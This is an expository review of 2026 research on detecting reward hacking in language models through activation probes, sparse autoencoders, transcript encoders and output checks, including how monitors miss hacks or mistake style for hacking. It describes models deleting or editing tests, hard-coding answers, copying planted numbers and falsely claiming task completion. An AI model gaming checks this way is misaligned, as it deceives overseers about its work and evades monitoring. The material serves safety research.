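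Researchers also have to choose whether to count failed hacks. For *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B and gave each one two labels. The first marks any attempted shortcut, such as deleting a test or hard-coding an answer, and GPT-5.4 judged most of these from the final files and test results. The second applies only if the shortcut also worked, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

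On problems where Qwen could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful hacks detected such hacks with AUROCs of 0.882 to 0.987 in comparisons between sessions on the same problem. Their AUROCs were only 0.133 to 0.650 at ranking all attempted shortcuts above honest work, compared with 0.962 to 0.998 for monitors trained on attempts. An AUROC of 0.133 means the monitor usually scored the shortcut lower than the honest work.

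The table applies each kind of label to four invented responses.

| Response | Model's training data | Label from tests | Label from a judge | Label from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the visible answers and passes only the visible tests | Hacking examples | Hack | Hack | Hack |
| Deletes a failing test, but another test still fails | Ordinary examples | No hack | Hack | No hack |
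| Makes an honest attempt but fails a hidden test | Ordinary examples | Hack | No hack | No hack |
| Solves the problem honestly | Hacking examples | No hack | No hack | Hack |

Public datasets have no common standard for labelling reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven of them. Fixed rules determined the labels in three, human reviewers checked two, language models checked two, and one had no check.

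### A monitor trained on the two extremes

The best-known activation monitor for reward hacking uses training data as its label. It relies on School of Reward Hacks (Taylor et al., 2025), a dataset of short, mostly harmless tasks. Each task specifies a flawed scoring rule, and the example answers exploit it. For example, an answer might fill a recommendation letter with superlatives because the score depends partly on the number of positive words.

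In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. For each model, they trained adapters on data containing 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% School of Reward Hacks examples, with the rest from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset.

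To build the monitor, they gave the 0% and 100% adapters the same prompts and recorded the residual stream at every generated token in the last four layers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. This is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation h from a few active features out of thousands. A common form is:

f = max(0, Wh + b), ĥ = Vf + c

Here f lists how active each feature is and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training keeps ĥ close to h and penalises active features, so most entries of f are zero. Ideally, each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, whereas a single number in h often reflects several. Wilhelm and colleagues used 8,000 features, about twice the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama's hidden states.

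Next, they standardised the features and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. This leaves the classifier with far fewer inputs. Finally, a logistic regression for each layer learned to predict whether a token came from the 0% adapter or the 100% adapter. The monitor averages this probability over the tokens of a response and then over the four layers:

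P(hack) = average over layers of [average over tokens of p]

If the four layer averages are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the score is 0.55, and the monitor flags the response because the score is at least 0.5. When the model reasons before it answers, the score uses only the reasoning tokens.

The monitor was not trained on activations from the mixed adapters, so its results on them show whether it works on new versions of the same model. Its average score rose with the share of hacking data in all three models, though in Qwen it levelled off at the higher shares. Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's, which they treated as the correct labels. GPT-4o saw the prompt and the answer, and decided whether the answer exploited the scoring rule or attempted the task honestly. The table gives F1 scores for answers without written reasoning. F1 is the harmonic mean of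 precision, the share of flagged answers that are hacks, and recall, the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

| Hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

### A hack, or exposure to hacking data

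It is hard to tell how much of these high scores comes from the monitor recognising individual hacks. Suppose an adapter hacks on 80 of 100 prompts. A monitor that flags all 100 answers has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89, although it cannot distinguish a hack from an honest answer. If the adapter hacks on only 20 prompts, the same monitor gets an F1 of 0.33. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o found a hack for each adapter, so the first case remains possible. The 1.000 in the top row is also hard to interpret. If the 0% adapters never hacked, F1 for hacks is undefined, and the 1.000 probably means only that the monitor and GPT-4o both found no hacks.

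The training labels are another reason for doubt. Every token from the 100% adapter counted as hacking, even if the answer was honest, and every token from the 0% adapter counted as benign. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting any consistent difference between the two adapters, such as a difference in tone or format caused by their training data. Jiang and colleagues point out that such labels identify the model version, not what it did on a particular occasion. Wilhelm and colleagues themselves describe the score as a signal of "reward-hacking exposure".

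The score rose steadily with the share of hacking data, which fits either reading, since more hacking data could produce both more hacks and a stronger trace of the data. The timing of the signal is also ambiguous. In Llama, the score was high early in the written reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Wilhelm and colleagues argue that early signals could reveal a hack before the user sees the answer. But a monitor that detects the adapter could also score highly from the first tokens, whether or not a hack follows.

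A better test would check whether a single adapter's hacked answers score higher than its honest answers to the same prompts. *HackTrace* comes close to this, because all its sessions come from one model, each session has its own label, and its main measure compares sessions on the same problem. The high AUROCs for monitors trained on attempts are therefore much better evidence that activations can reveal hacking behaviour.

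The results in *HackTrace* are weaker evidence that activations reveal something hidden. When Qwen could edit the tests, 98.2% of its shortcuts changed them, so comparing the test files before and after would catch nearly all of these shortcuts. The best monitor combined activations with 22 features of the final files and reached an average AUROC of 0.997.

Wilhelm and colleagues' evaluation could not have shown that their monitor had an advantage over reading the answer, because GPT-4o labeled the answers from their text. If the monitor had found a hack that was not apparent in the answer, it would have counted as a false positive. They also did not include a text-only baseline. Quan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B, with no special training, separated hacked from clean answers in School of Reward Hacks with an AUROC of 0.869 from the text alone.

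### The same score in an agent

An agent can exploit a reward only if its environment offers a way to do so, so an internal signal of reward hacking may not lead to a hack. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) applied the same monitor to ReAct agents, which alternate between written reasoning and actions. The main environment was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, modified to include actions that raise a proxy reward without completing the task, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. Because each exploit is an action in the environment, it can be labeled without using a judge or knowing which adapter the model had.

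The results for Qwen show how loosely the score tracked exploitation.

| Hacking data | Steps | Average hack score | Steps with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 609 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 609 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 609 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The paper reports a 45.0% exploit rate for the 50% adapter, but this appears to count each exploit twice, because it adds two categories whose rates are identical for every adapter. Counting only one category gives about 184 exploits in total, which matches the number in the paper's prediction test, so the table uses the single-category rate.

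Among the Qwen adapters, the one trained only on hacking data had the highest average score but rarely exploited the environment. The 5% adapter's average was nearly three times that of the 10% adapter, yet it exploited the environment far less often. The adapter with no hacking data averaged 0.495, just under the 0.5 threshold that the original monitor used for chat, whereas the corresponding averages were only 0.005 for Llama and 0.075 for Falcon. But with adapters trained only on hacking data, Llama and Falcon averaged 0.751 and 0.999, and neither produced an exploit.

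Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score describes a latent tendency that leads to a hack only in some situations. The results also fit the simpler explanation that the score mostly reflects the adapter's training data. Either way, a developer could not use the score directly as the probability of a hack.

To improve the predictions, they added entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

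H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For both the hack score and entropy, the predictor used the average over the reasoning, the average over the last fifth of the reasoning, the last value, and measures of how the signal changed. It also used the length allowed for reasoning, the position in the task, the previous action, and whether the environment offered an exploit.

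A logistic regression used these features to predict whether the next action would be an exploit, and whether it would fall into a broader category of undesirable actions that includes invalid moves and steps away from the goal. A random ranking gets an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) equal to the share of positive cases, and the gain in the table is the improvement over that share. The last column gives the share of positive cases found by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps.

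| Next action | Features | AUROC | AUPRC gain | Found in riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | Hack score | 0.565 | 0.020 | 19.7% |
| Undesirable | Entropy | 0.601 | 0.102 | 25.7% |
| Undesirable | All internal features and context | 0.667 | 0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Hack score | 0.769 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Hack score and entropy | 0.744 | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | All internal features and context | 0.756 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

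The hack score was almost useless for detecting undesirable actions. The 20% of steps with the highest scores contained 19.7% of these actions, about what random selection would give. Adding entropy and context helped, but many of these actions are ordinary mistakes. There is only weak evidence that the extra features help detect exploits, which are the actual reward hacks. Entropy improved the AUPRC, but the hack score alone had the best AUROC and captured the most exploits in the riskiest 20% of steps. Flagging those steps still produced about eleven false alarms for every exploit found.

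Around three quarters of the exploits came from the 50% adapter, so the hack score may predict exploits partly by identifying that adapter. But it also predicted exploits in a separate analysis of the 50% adapter, with an AUROC of 0.834 at one reasoning length, though this was the best of several saved results and involved only 39 exploits. The score therefore seems to contain some information about what the agent will do next, in addition to which adapter it has.

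The evidence from WebShop, a simulated online store, is weaker. The researchers tested the hack score and entropy only in a single combination, so the results do not show what each contributed. For bad purchases, the AUROC was 0.596 for Qwen, with 30 cases, and 0.649 for Llama, with 12. A bad purchase may be a mistake rather than reward hacking, so even a high AUROC would be weak evidence that the method detects reward hacking.

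Wilhelm and Kao also tested whether the hack direction affects behaviour. In ALFWorld, subtracting it from Qwen's activations reduced exploitation with some of the mixed adapters. They compared these runs with unsteered ones but not with runs steered along a random direction, so the reduction may not be specific to the hack direction.

### Whether one detector covers different hacks

School of Reward Hacks mostly teaches a model to exploit scoring rules in the text it writes, whereas the ALFWorld agent had to exploit them through its actions. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between hacks more directly in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They studied sycophancy, length bias (earning reward with longer but not better answers) and code gaming, which includes hard-coding answers and tampering with tests.

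Beigi and colleagues train two models against each other. The "Hacker", which starts as a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. The "Auditor", a neural network with 25 to 50 million parameters, learns to distinguish the Hacker's responses from genuine ones. They then use the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses when training another model.

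The Auditor reads the activations of the reward model, not those of the Hacker or the model that developers would deploy. The reward model processes the prompt and the finished response, and the Auditor takes the activations just before the final score. Its findings are therefore about how the reward model represents a text, and can't show whether the model that wrote the text represented it as a hack.

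The labels again depend on where a response came from. Genuine examples are responses that people preferred in the reward model's training data, and exploits are responses by the Hacker. Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 of each, all with high rewards. The average probability it assigned to a response being genuine was 0.82 for the genuine responses and 0.19 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor separated the groups more widely, but it had been trained on responses from these two sources and GPT-4 had not, so differences in style between the sources may have helped it.

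The next table gives the AUROC of Auditors trained on one kind of hack and tested on each of the three.

| Tested on | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Length bias | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Code gaming | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias was almost as good at detecting the other. Transfer to or from code gaming was poor, with AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.62. To explain this, Beigi and colleagues plotted the reward model's activations in two dimensions. Sycophantic and overlong responses occupied nearly the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster nearby. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the first two exploit similar features of the reward model, such as superficial signs of helpfulness. But sycophancy and length bias appear in prose and code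 gaming appears in programs, so the clusters could simply reflect the kind of text.

Hacking transferred between tasks more readily than the Auditor's ability to detect it. Training the Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, but an Auditor trained on code gaming detected sycophancy with an AUROC of only 0.62. Training the Hacker on sycophancy raised its code-gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%, and an Auditor trained on sycophancy detected code gaming with an AUROC of 0.58. A developer who monitors only for the hack rewarded in training could therefore miss others that develop alongside it.

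Detectors that read text have a similar problem. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacks in five datasets and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on five of the six held-out datasets, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984, but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks.

### Reading the agent's transcript with another model

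Without access to an agent's hidden states, a developer can still run the agent's transcript through a separate model and probe that model. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, did this with an encoder of 14 million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop. The encoder turns the transcript of a command-line task into 128 numbers. The researchers trained it to place two transcripts close together if they matched on whether the agent received the reward, whether it hacked, and whether its prompt had told it to hack. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to the encoder's output.

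On transcripts from new tasks, the probe had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of hacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 as a judge on a subset, where the probe's AUROC was 0.965 and the judge's was 0.951. By their rough estimate, the probe cost about a ten-thousandth as much per transcript as the judge.

Most of this performance depended on the agent's written reasoning.

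| Input to the encoder | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Reasoning removed only for the test | 0.621 | 9% |
| Reasoning removed for training and the test | 0.763 | 23% |

The score in the second row is lower than the agent's actions alone allow, because the encoder had learned to rely on reasoning that was then removed. A new encoder trained without the reasoning reached 0.763. Larger models get more from the actions. The dataset's published results for language-model judges include an AUROC of 0.917 without the reasoning.

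The way the data were made may also have inflated the main result. The agents hacked because their prompts told them to. The dataset's developers then had a language model rewrite the agents' messages to remove references to hacking. Belenky and colleagues discarded about a third of the rewritten transcripts, which still mentioned the agent's assigned role. Only the hacking transcripts were rewritten, so the encoder may have partly learned to recognise the style of the rewritten messages. If so, removing the messages would also remove that clue and contribute to the fall from 0.947 to 0.621.

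Nevertheless, monitors that read only text are hard for activation monitors to beat. In *RH-Detect*, the best language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.962 across six datasets without special training. The four strongest judges that covered all six datasets were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two in which agents used tools over many turns. Activation monitors would have the most room to improve on the judges there, but Wilhelm and Kao's results for agents include no comparison with a judge that reads the transcript.

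## Whether activations give early warning of reward hacking during reinforcement learning

A warning of reward hacking can be early in two senses. It can come before a model finishes a particular answer or action, in time to stop that hack. To give this kind of warning, a probe has to distinguish answers that will be hacks from answers that will not, often from the same model on the same prompt. A warning can also come before hacking becomes common in a training run, in time for developers to stop the run or repair the reward. This only requires a probe to distinguish between checkpoints, which it might do even if it cannot tell which answers will be hacks.

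Two experiments from mid-2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether activations can provide such warnings. On coding problems, internal signals rose dozens of training steps before hacking took hold. On arithmetic problems, a probe detected nearly every hack but was no more useful than a string match. The results differ largely because the coding experiment tested the second sense, while the arithmetic experiment mostly tested the first.

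### Three abilities that develop before hacking

In the coding experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO. The proxy reward came from an incomplete test harness that a program could pass in three illegitimate ways, such as ending the process before the tests ran. The gold reward came from a fuller evaluation. A solution counted as a hack if its proxy score was at least 0.8 and its gold score was below 0.1.

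The share of solutions that passed the proxy climbed to 86%, while the share that passed the gold evaluation peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Hacking grew over the last sixty steps to nearly 65% of solutions.

The researchers measured three abilities throughout training: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the proxy will accept it, and explaining how it could pass the proxy while failing the task. For example, if a program only returns stored answers to the visible tests, a model with all three abilities would recognise that the program is wrong, predict that it will pass, and explain that the tests cover only the cases whose answers are stored.

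Much of the evidence comes from questions put to the model, which the researchers call "direct probes", rather than from its activations. Each question shows the model a task and a finished solution and asks about one of the three abilities. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then grade the reply from 0 to 5.

Every checkpoint answered questions about the same diagnostic set of solutions, all of which passed the proxy and failed the gold evaluation. The combined score is the share of these solutions for which the model's replies score at least 4 on all three abilities. Because the solutions stay fixed, a rise in the score can't come from the model writing different code. But a developer needs examples of the hack to build the set, so this method is easier to use for a known loophole than an unknown one.

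The ability to judge correctness emerged first, passing a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, followed by predicting the proxy at step 47 and explaining the exploit at step 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began at about step 164. Sustained hacking here means a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row.

That lead depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. They describe 0.35 as a descriptive threshold and report that nearby values give the same order. The 25% threshold matters more, because a check that can detect the hack may have been flagging examples for many steps before the model reaches it.

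A more informative comparison takes 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and groups them by their current hack rate. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low combined score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle group | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than those that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of cases but had a low score. The score therefore helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known. It might add less to a forecast that also used the training step and the recent trend in hacking, since the score and the hack rate both rise with time, and the groups are wide enough to put a checkpoint at 4% and rising with one that has never hacked.

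### What the activations add to the questions

For the activation evidence, the researchers fitted a separate set of vectors at step 200, one for each ability at each layer, using the graded replies as labels. They then froze the vectors and applied them to activations from earlier checkpoints. They took these activations as each checkpoint processed the same questions about fixed solutions, before it began its reply.

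Had the activations come from each checkpoint's own solutions, a higher score might only have meant that the code now contained hacks. Refitting the vectors at each checkpoint would have made it unclear whether a change in accuracy came from the model or from the new fit. However, a frozen vector would miss an ability if an early checkpoint represented it along a different direction.

This kind of representation drift was tiny in a related experiment. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) extracted directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated from pairs of everyday sentences. After reinforcement learning, with or without hacking, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. This supports using frozen directions, though the two models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters and the everyday sentences were not about exploits.

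On held-out examples in the coding experiment, the vectors reached AUROCs of 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting the proxy and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. On kinds of exploit absent from the fitting data, they reached 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. Vectors fitted to shuffled labels stayed near chance. The signals appeared a few steps before the corresponding replies, at steps 22, 43 and 96.

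These vectors could not have given a live warning in the same run, because the researchers fitted them at step 200, after hacking had taken over. A developer would have to take them from an earlier run and hope that they worked on the next one. Because of how the training data was labelled, the vectors only predict how well the model is about to answer a question, and a developer who has already posed the question could let the model answer it. The vectors crossed their threshold four to seven steps before the model's answers crossed theirs, but the two thresholds are on different scales.

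Activations provide better evidence about what causes hacking. Removing the three directions together lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or directions for coding success. Coding accuracy without the exploitable evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing the coding-success directions lowered it to 44%. But removing the three directions also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the proxy and increased ordinary failures. The directions therefore seem to affect how the model responds to the evaluator in general, not just whether it hacks.

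| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The combined score rises about 40 steps before sustained hacking | Questions |
| The score helps to predict the hack rate 20 steps later | Questions |
| The score stays high after the gold reward suppresses hacking | Questions |
| The three abilities are decodable before the reply | Activations, with labels from the replies |
| Removing the directions reduces hacking | Activations |

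The third finding is that the score reflects the model's ability to hack more than whether it is about to. Around step 180, the researchers replaced the proxy with the gold reward. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the combined score stayed near 0.73. A monitor with a threshold of 0.35 would have kept raising alarms even though the model rarely hacked. Those alarms would still have correctly indicated a risk, because when the researchers restored the exploitable proxy after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

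The relation between score and behaviour also varies by model. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a final score of 0.82 and hacked 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower score, 0.78, but hacked 65% of the time. A threshold chosen on one model may therefore predict hacking poorly in another.

### A planted bug that a string match can find

The arithmetic experiment, from July 2026, used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The model had to evaluate expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18 from left to right. Its grader had a planted bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, which is 55 in this example.

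At first the model never found the bug, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. The researcher then made the hack easier to find by putting the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", adding a worked example that copied such a number, and lengthening the sums to eight terms. In about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0% to 100% and true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

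The researcher fitted logistic-regression probes to the trained model's activations and tested them on different prompts. The table shows AUROCs for separating hacked answers from honest ones, except in the last row, which shows accuracy.

| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe, average over the completion | 0.998 |
| Probe, first few tokens of the completion | 0.996 |
| Probe, last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
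| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's output probability | 0.91 |
| Does the answer match the number in the prompt? | 100% accuracy |

The hacked completion was only an answer marker followed by the copied number, so even its first few tokens contained the hack. Before the model wrote anything, the probe was barely better than guessing, so it failed as a warning in the first sense.

The researcher concludes that whether the model copies is determined while it samples the answer. This is possible, and if the same prompt can lead to either outcome at random, no probe on the prompt could score much higher than 0.565. But the probe came from a trained checkpoint, and by then the hack rate in training had reached nearly 100%. If honest answers were scarce, the 0.565 may be a noisy estimate.

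This result does not contradict the coding experiment, because it does not show whether activations at earlier checkpoints could have forecast the rise in hacking. Hacking took over in five steps, so there was also very little time to give a warning.

### Why the disguised hack never appeared

A probe would be more useful for a hack that looks like honest work. To try to produce such a hack, the researcher required at least four lines of working but did not check whether the steps were right. Copying the planted number alone no longer earned a reward, but the model could still write plausible steps and finish with that number. It did not learn to do this. The hack rate reached 6% once and otherwise stayed at zero, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

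The researcher's explanation is that the model never sampled a complete fake solution, so GRPO could not reward one. The brief rise to 6% suggests that some answers were counted as hacks, though they might have been honest mistakes that happened to match the planted number. Another explanation is competition from honest answers. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, seven correct and one a disguised hack. All eight earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the hack is not reinforced. If the other seven were wrong, the hack would have an advantage of about +2.6.

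*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted model training company Prime Intellect, supports the role of competition. Prime Intellect gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the word was "Tuesday", the share of the model's stories about an ancient forest that contained it rose from 0.16% before training to 47.7% after 100 steps. In separate writing tasks, the hidden word spread fastest when the stated requirements were so strict that the model could hardly earn the visible reward, and more slowly when the model could still improve on them. Wu and Tang similarly found in code that the fewer correct solutions they allowed to contribute to each update, the sooner successful hacking took over.

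A disguised hack might therefore appear with harder sums or longer training. It might also never appear, since a complete fake solution is much less likely to occur by chance than one unusual word. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that even deliberate attempts to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning failed at first with Qwen 3 models. The arithmetic experiment used one small model, one artificial task and single training runs, so it cannot show how often reinforcement learning produces hidden hacks. It does show that a probe with an almost perfect AUROC can still add nothing to a check of the answer.

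### Warnings during a long answer or task

Longer outputs leave more time between the first sign of a hack and the hack itself. Jiang and colleagues tested their activation monitor on unfinished coding turns. Three quarters of the way through the final turn, it had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a second probe applied to activations after an added question about honesty. On problems with tests the model could not edit, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.716 a quarter of the way through, compared with 0.599 for the second probe.

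These points are fractions of the finished turn, so they do not show how far ahead of the shortcut the signal appeared. By the three-quarter mark, the model may already have written the shortcut. The same doubt applies to Wilhelm and colleagues' claim that activation monitors can act before text reaches the user. A system can hold back text until a monitor has checked it, but a text classifier could also check the text during that delay.

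In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring lead time before a single act of hacking. They had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as restoring a chair, went well or badly. From these stories, without any examples of hacking, they computed a difference-of-means direction for "task badness". They then tracked it in agents working on coding tasks with contradictory tests, where the agents could succeed only by cheating.

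In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before an agent first tampered with a test file, and it diverged between cheating runs and the others about five turns before the tampering. The size of the rise distinguished 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. The level alone did not predict cheating well, since 73% of the runs that never cheated at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

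A live monitor would have a harder task than the researchers, who knew when each cheating run had cheated and aligned the other runs to the turn when cheating typically occurred. A monitor has to check at every turn whether a rise is large enough to flag, which creates many chances for a false alarm. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal also failed to distinguish cheating from honest failure. In Qwen, subtracting the direction cut cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, so the direction can influence the behaviour, but the amount subtracted was about ten times the natural rise before a hack. None of these runs involved training, so they are evidence only for the first sense of early warning.

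### Forecasts that need no activations

For early warning in the second sense, methods that use only outputs are a strong alternative to activations. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast hacking before a training run begins. Their simulator assigns each prompt probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer, then estimates how the answers sampled at each step change those probabilities across all prompts. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used it to forecast when at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would be hacks.

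Across eight new training set-ups, the median forecast was off by 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because repeated runs of the same set-up can turn at different times. A lead seen in a single run is therefore weak evidence. The initial hack rate was not enough for a forecast either, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to turn. The simulator depends on a detector that recognises hacks in the earlier runs, and on new runs drawing from the same pool of prompts.

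Output checks can also look for failed attempts at reward hacking. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step, but their solutions failed even the rewritten tests. They mostly stopped trying after about ten steps, then tried again from about step 25 and succeeded. Counting attempts would have given a warning long before the hacking succeeded, although the lull might have made it look like a false alarm. The shortcut direction separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but its average value rose together with the hack rate, and Wu and Tang do not show that it rose first.

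Some apparent precursors give no early warning. Prime Intellect found that the variance of the hidden reward within groups of answers peaked within two steps of the hack taking off, which it defined as the hack's frequency passing 50%. A peak near that point would be expected from arithmetic alone, because a hack that is either present or absent, with probability p of being present, has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5.

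EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tried to detect rising risk while hacks were still rare. It started a model's reasoning with text that leads towards an exploit, then combined how often the model hacked with the probability the model assigned to that text. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated exploit types that later became common from those that did not. But there were only 16 cases, most of the negative cases came from models with no training on exploits, and the training was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

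Their analysis of the earliest hacks complicates the finding that, in the coding experiment, the model could explain an exploit before sustained hacking began. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 hacks had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. The share fell to 16.7% later, when hacks were common. The first hacks may be accidents that training then reinforces. If so, a signal of deliberate exploitation could predict the later surge but miss the hacks that start it.

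### Measuring the lead a probe adds

The useful quantity is the time between a probe's alarm and the alarm from the best output check:

added lead = step of the output alarm − step of the probe alarm

If the probe raises an alarm at step 124, an output check raises one at step 140 and sustained hacking begins at step 164, the probe gives 40 steps of warning, but only 16 more than the output check. The output check's timing is hypothetical, but its alarm could easily come that early. Deng and colleagues' runs produced roughly 250 answers per training step. At a hack rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 250 answers is a hack is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. An output check that recognises the hack would therefore find an example long before the rate reached 25%.

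A convincing test would use earlier runs to fix the probe and its threshold, then follow many new runs, including some in which the model never starts hacking. The output check should have the same information: the current hack rate, its trend, failed attempts and the training step. The probe and the output check should have the same false-alarm rate on the runs without hacking. Open environments make this feasible. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* comes with several that have the same three loopholes as the coding experiment, and it already tracks hack rates during training.

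A probe is most useful when the output check does not detect the hack. Both mid-2026 experiments used tasks whose answers could be checked reliably. But when a language model scores essays or advice against a list of criteria, developers usually cannot observe the true quality, so a rising score may mean either better answers or better exploitation of the judge. This uncertainty also makes it hard to label examples for a probe, or to tell afterwards whether its warning came early.

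## When an accurate probe is reading something else

In the arithmetic experiment, a probe separated hacked answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but so did a string match. Researchers name a probe after its labels, but fitting only finds some feature of the activations that varies with them. That feature may be the wording of the text, the style of a scene or the answer that the prompt calls for, and a good score on similar test data does not show which. Most direct tests of this problem use probes for lying and deception. Researchers fit probes for sycophancy, uncertainty and reward hacking in the same way, so those probes could have the same problem.

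### Shuffled labels and text-only baselines

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a linear probe fitted on a few hundred examples can usually separate any two groups of those examples, even groups drawn at random. The shuffled-label control tests whether a result could arise this way. As *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it, the researcher randomly reassigns the training labels, keeps the activations and test labels unchanged, and refits the probe. The new probe should do no better than chance on held-out examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for whether a count was odd or even averaged 49.8% to 50.2% accuracy, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

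How the labels are shuffled also matters. Suppose most sycophantic replies in a dataset are about history and most candid ones about science. A probe that only detects the topic would easily beat a control with labels shuffled across the whole dataset, because that shuffle also breaks the link between topic and label. Shuffling within each topic keeps the link, so the control probe would also score well, showing that topic alone could explain the accuracy. Villuri and colleagues took this precaution by shuffling labels only among logic problems with the same logical structure.

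A probe can pass this control and still detect little more than words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tested whether probes could identify which of ten emotions a description expressed. Its table includes a classifier that only counts and weights the words in the description.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe fitted on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Words only | 54.6% |
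| Probe on token vectors before the first layer | 54.5% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe scores far above the shuffled control, but the words-only classifier's lead over chance is more than four fifths as large as the probe's. Only the remaining nine points are evidence that the activations add information beyond the words.

A baseline should have access to all the text the model has processed at the point where the probe is applied. For written conclusions, Villuri and colleagues used ten text features that described the finished answer, including its length and completeness. In a 4-billion-parameter model, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Before the answer begins, the natural baseline is the difficulty of the question, and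 four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, beat every probe at that position.

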